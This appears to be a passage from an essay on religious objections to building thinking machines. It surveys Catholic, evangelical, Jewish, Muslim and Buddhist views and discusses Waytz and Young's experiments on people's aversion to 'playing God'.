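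Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) is the usual example of the dangers of playing God, and it supports the last of these objections at least as well as the others. Victor Frankenstein imagines that "a new species would bless me as its creator and source", but he runs away as soon as his creature opens its eyes. The creature learns to speak by listening to a family through a wall, and it reads *Paradise Lost*. It turns to murder only after everyone it meets has rejected it. Victor's experiment succeeds, but much of the suffering follows from his refusal to take responsibility for the mind he has made.

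### What religious bodies and writers say now

The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025) comes close to the theological objection, stating that AI has "sophisticated abilities to perform tasks, but not the ability to think". The Vatican accepts that machines often match or surpass people in speed and skill. It objects that researchers define intelligence by the tasks a system can perform, whereas human intelligence belongs to the whole person, body and soul, and includes moral judgement, love and openness to God. A machine could therefore meet most definitions of AGI and still not think in the Vatican's sense.

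The Vatican seems undecided about whether the limits of machines are permanent. *Antiqua et Nova* refers to "inherent limitations" that come from working by logic and mathematics, but also says that AI "cannot currently" replicate moral discernment. It calls AGI hypothetical without declaring it impossible. In *AI*, an article for the Vatican's newspaper, Tornielli (2025) takes the document to mean that AI cannot think. Commonweal, an American Catholic magazine, reads it as making a much weaker claim, meant to temper hopes and fears about human-level AGI in the foreseeable future.

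*Antiqua et Nova* also bases human dignity on being created in God's image, so an unconscious patient has as much of it as a professor. A Catholic who accepts this has less reason to find clever machines humiliating. The document's main religious warning is that people may fall into idolatry by treating AI as greater than themselves and looking to it for meaning. That is an objection to worshipping machines, and someone could build AGI without doing so. The Vatican describes science and technology as part of people's "collaboration" with God, rather than as a theft from him.

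Pope Leo XIV made a similar argument in *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal letter on Church teaching) released in May 2026. According to Engadget's *Pope Leo calls for AI to serve humanity and not concentrate power*, he wrote that AI systems "merely imitate certain functions of human intelligence", and that they have no body, feel no joy or pain, and do not understand what they produce. He also compared the rise of AI to the Tower of Babel, a biblical story in which God punishes people for their hubris, according to NPR's *Pope Leo reminds us of the value of our shared humanity* (2026). That makes the comparison sound like a charge of playing God.

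Leo uses the Babel story more specifically. *Leo's First Encyclical*, from Where Peter Is, reports that he presented the first choice as one between building Babel and rebuilding Jerusalem, which a whole people does together in the Bible, rather than as one for or against technology. According to OSV News' *'Magnifica Humanitas'*, by "Babel syndrome" he meant an idolatry of profit that sacrifices the weak, together with the pretence that data can capture everything about a person. He also asked for a slower pace at times. These are objections to how and why companies build AI, and they would apply whether or not a machine could ever think.

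In September 2026 Leo told reporters that experts' concerns about AI going rogue were not "fake news", according to Associated Press' *Contradicting Trump, Pope Leo says artificial intelligence safety concerns not 'fake news'*. This is consistent with his view that machines understand nothing, since a machine can cause a disaster without understanding what it is doing. In a speech the next month, quoted in Marcus's *Report from the Vatican* (2026), he said that people must "guide, change and, when necessary, reject" applications of AI. He considered the most urgent task to be finding international institutions that could put ethical principles into practice, according to Associated Press' *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional* (2026).

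American evangelicals have been more explicit about what machines might achieve. In 2019 the ethics commission of the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant body in the United States, published a statement of principles on AI that dozens of evangelical leaders had signed. The signers expected AI to far surpass many human abilities, but they denied that it would ever equal people in worth and opposed giving it the authority over creation that God gave to humans. This position accepts much of what AI companies predict and still holds that humans are unique, because it bases their uniqueness on their relationship with God.

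Some religious people want nobody to build machines that outthink us yet, because they accept that such machines are possible. In October 2025 Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan who has advised the Vatican on AI, signed a call to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks, along with scientists and other public figures. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be made safely and the public strongly supported it. These conditions respond to the worries about acting beyond our knowledge and controlling other people's fate. If making such a mind were an offence against God in itself, no amount of safety research or public support would make it acceptable.

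In some Jewish stories, making an artificial man is no sin. In the Talmud, a rabbi named Rava creates a man and sends him to Rabbi Zeira. Zeira speaks to the man, gets no answer, concludes that he is artificial and tells him to return to dust. This use of conversation to identify an artificial man came some 1,600 years before Turing, though today's machines would be able to answer. The same passage teaches that righteous people could create a world if they wished, and it does not criticise Rava.

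Later rabbis asked how Jewish law applied to such beings. In the early 18th century Zvi Ashkenazi decided that a golem could not be one of the ten men needed for public prayer. In 2019 the law committee of Judaism's Conservative movement approved a paper by Rabbi Daniel Nevins on similar questions about robots, including whether one could perform a religious duty or count as a person. Rabbis can ask these questions without assuming that it was wrong to build the machine.

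Muslims can find support for both sides. Waytz and Young note that a strict reading of *tawhid*, the oneness of God, would forbid people to take on God's role, while the Sufi tradition allows them to take on divine traits so that God acts through them. In a well-known saying, Muhammad warns that God will challenge image-makers to bring their images to life. But in the Quran, Jesus shapes a bird out of clay, breathes into it, and it lives by God's permission. In this story, a person makes the body and God gives it life, much as Turing imagined for machines.

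In 2023 the Muslim scholar Abdallah bin Bayyah and a member of Israel's Chief Rabbinate Council signed the Rome Call for AI Ethics, which the Vatican had launched with Microsoft and IBM. Its principles include transparency, fairness and security. It sets conditions for using AI and leaves open whether a machine could think.

Some Buddhists have little objection to machines with minds. In *The Buddha in the Robot* (1974), the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori argued that robots, like everything else, have the potential to become Buddhas. In 2019 a temple in Kyoto introduced a robot that gives sermons. The Dalai Lama told scientists in the 1980s that he could not entirely rule out a stream of consciousness entering a computer if the physical conditions and the karma were right. Turing similarly suggested that God might give a soul to a good enough machine, but the possibility the Dalai Lama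 described does not depend on God.

Christoph Bartneck and colleagues surveyed attitudes to robots in seven countries in the 2000s and found that Americans were the most positive and the Japanese were not especially so. These results don't support the generalization that Buddhist countries welcome robots and Christian ones fear them.

### Experiments on aversion to playing God

Waytz and Young ran what they believe were the first systematic experiments on people's aversion to playing God. All the participants in their main studies were American. For several studies they wrote a seven-item scale to measure this aversion, with statements such as "playing God is morally wrong". The table gives the main results, with ratings out of 7. A negative correlation or coefficient means that one measure tends to fall as the other rises.

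| Participants | What they did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 164 | Half rated how far 19 scientific procedures, such as human cloning, involved playing God, and half rated how morally acceptable they were | Correlation of −0.50 |
| 365 | Rated four practices on both questions | −0.45 for genetically modified food, −0.43 for childhood vaccines, −0.25 for military drones, −0.17 for technologies that warm the climate |
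| 304 | Completed the scale and decided how to fund government agencies | Greater aversion predicted less money for the National Science Foundation (−0.30) and more for defence (0.21) |
| 275 | Completed the scale and divided 30 real cents between themselves and two charities | Less for stem cell research (−0.13), more for reducing gun violence (0.18) |
| 306 | Completed the scale and divided 30 cents between two charities fighting vitamin A deficiency | Less for the one using genetically modified rice (−0.13), though they had read that it was the better solution |
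| 494 | Compared an established scientific practice with a new one that reduced its risks | The new one seemed more like playing God (3.36 against 3.09) and less acceptable (5.08 against 5.26) |
| 903 | Made the same comparison, or compared an old and a new way to sentence drug offenders | New was less acceptable in science but more acceptable in law |
| 743 | Wrote about themselves or someone else playing God, or about cooking a meal, then rated the 19 procedures | More acceptable after writing about playing God (4.06 and 4.04) than about a meal (3.82) |

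People's religiosity and belief in God did not explain most of these results. This suggests that atheists can share the aversion, perhaps as a feeling that people should not tamper with nature. But playing God and tampering with nature are different ideas. In a pilot study, people thought airline bosses who conspired to fix prices were playing God but not tampering with nature, which fits the use of "playing God" to mean controlling other people's lives.

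The correlations are weaker evidence about causes than they may seem. Waytz and Young's study of four practices used a dictionary definition of playing God that included interfering in matters beyond the "appropriate" sphere of human influence. Anyone who thinks vaccination is wrong will probably also think it is inappropriate, so part of the correlation may come from asking nearly the same question twice. People may also decide first that something is wrong and then call it playing God, as Waytz and Young acknowledge.

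The writing experiment was meant to test causes, but the researchers left out participants who could not think of an example. This probably removed few people writing about meals and many writing about playing God. Those who said they had never played God may have been the most averse to it, and leaving them out would make the remaining group look more tolerant. Waytz and Young report that the unequal group sizes do not account for the result, but equal numbers would not guarantee that the groups had similar attitudes.

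The finding about novelty is more convincing, because the same participants judged both practices and the new one was safer. The difference was small, about a fifth of a point in moral acceptability. If novelty is part of what makes something seem like playing God, the complaint should fade as a technology becomes familiar. IVF shocked many people when the first baby was born in 1978, but after millions of births it seems ordinary to most. By the same reasoning, people may stop thinking of intelligent machines as an offence against God simply because they use them every day, whether or not the machines are safe.

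None of the experiments included questions about machines that think. The closest example was military drones, where the correlation was fairly weak, and people have reasons unrelated to minds for disliking weapons.

Later experiments suggest that thinking about God can even make people more willing to rely on AI. In 2023 Mustafa Karataş and Keisha Cutright reported eight experiments with 2,462 participants, some of whom they had prompted to think about God. Those participants were more open than the others to AI recommendations on matters from food to dental treatment. Karataş and Cutright suggest that thinking about God makes people feel small and reminds them that humans make mistakes, which reduces their preference for human advisers. Other researchers have failed to reproduce the results of several older experiments that reminded people of God, so this finding needs independent confirmation.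 The experiments also tested only whether people would take advice from a machine, and a person might do that while believing that nobody should build one with a mind.
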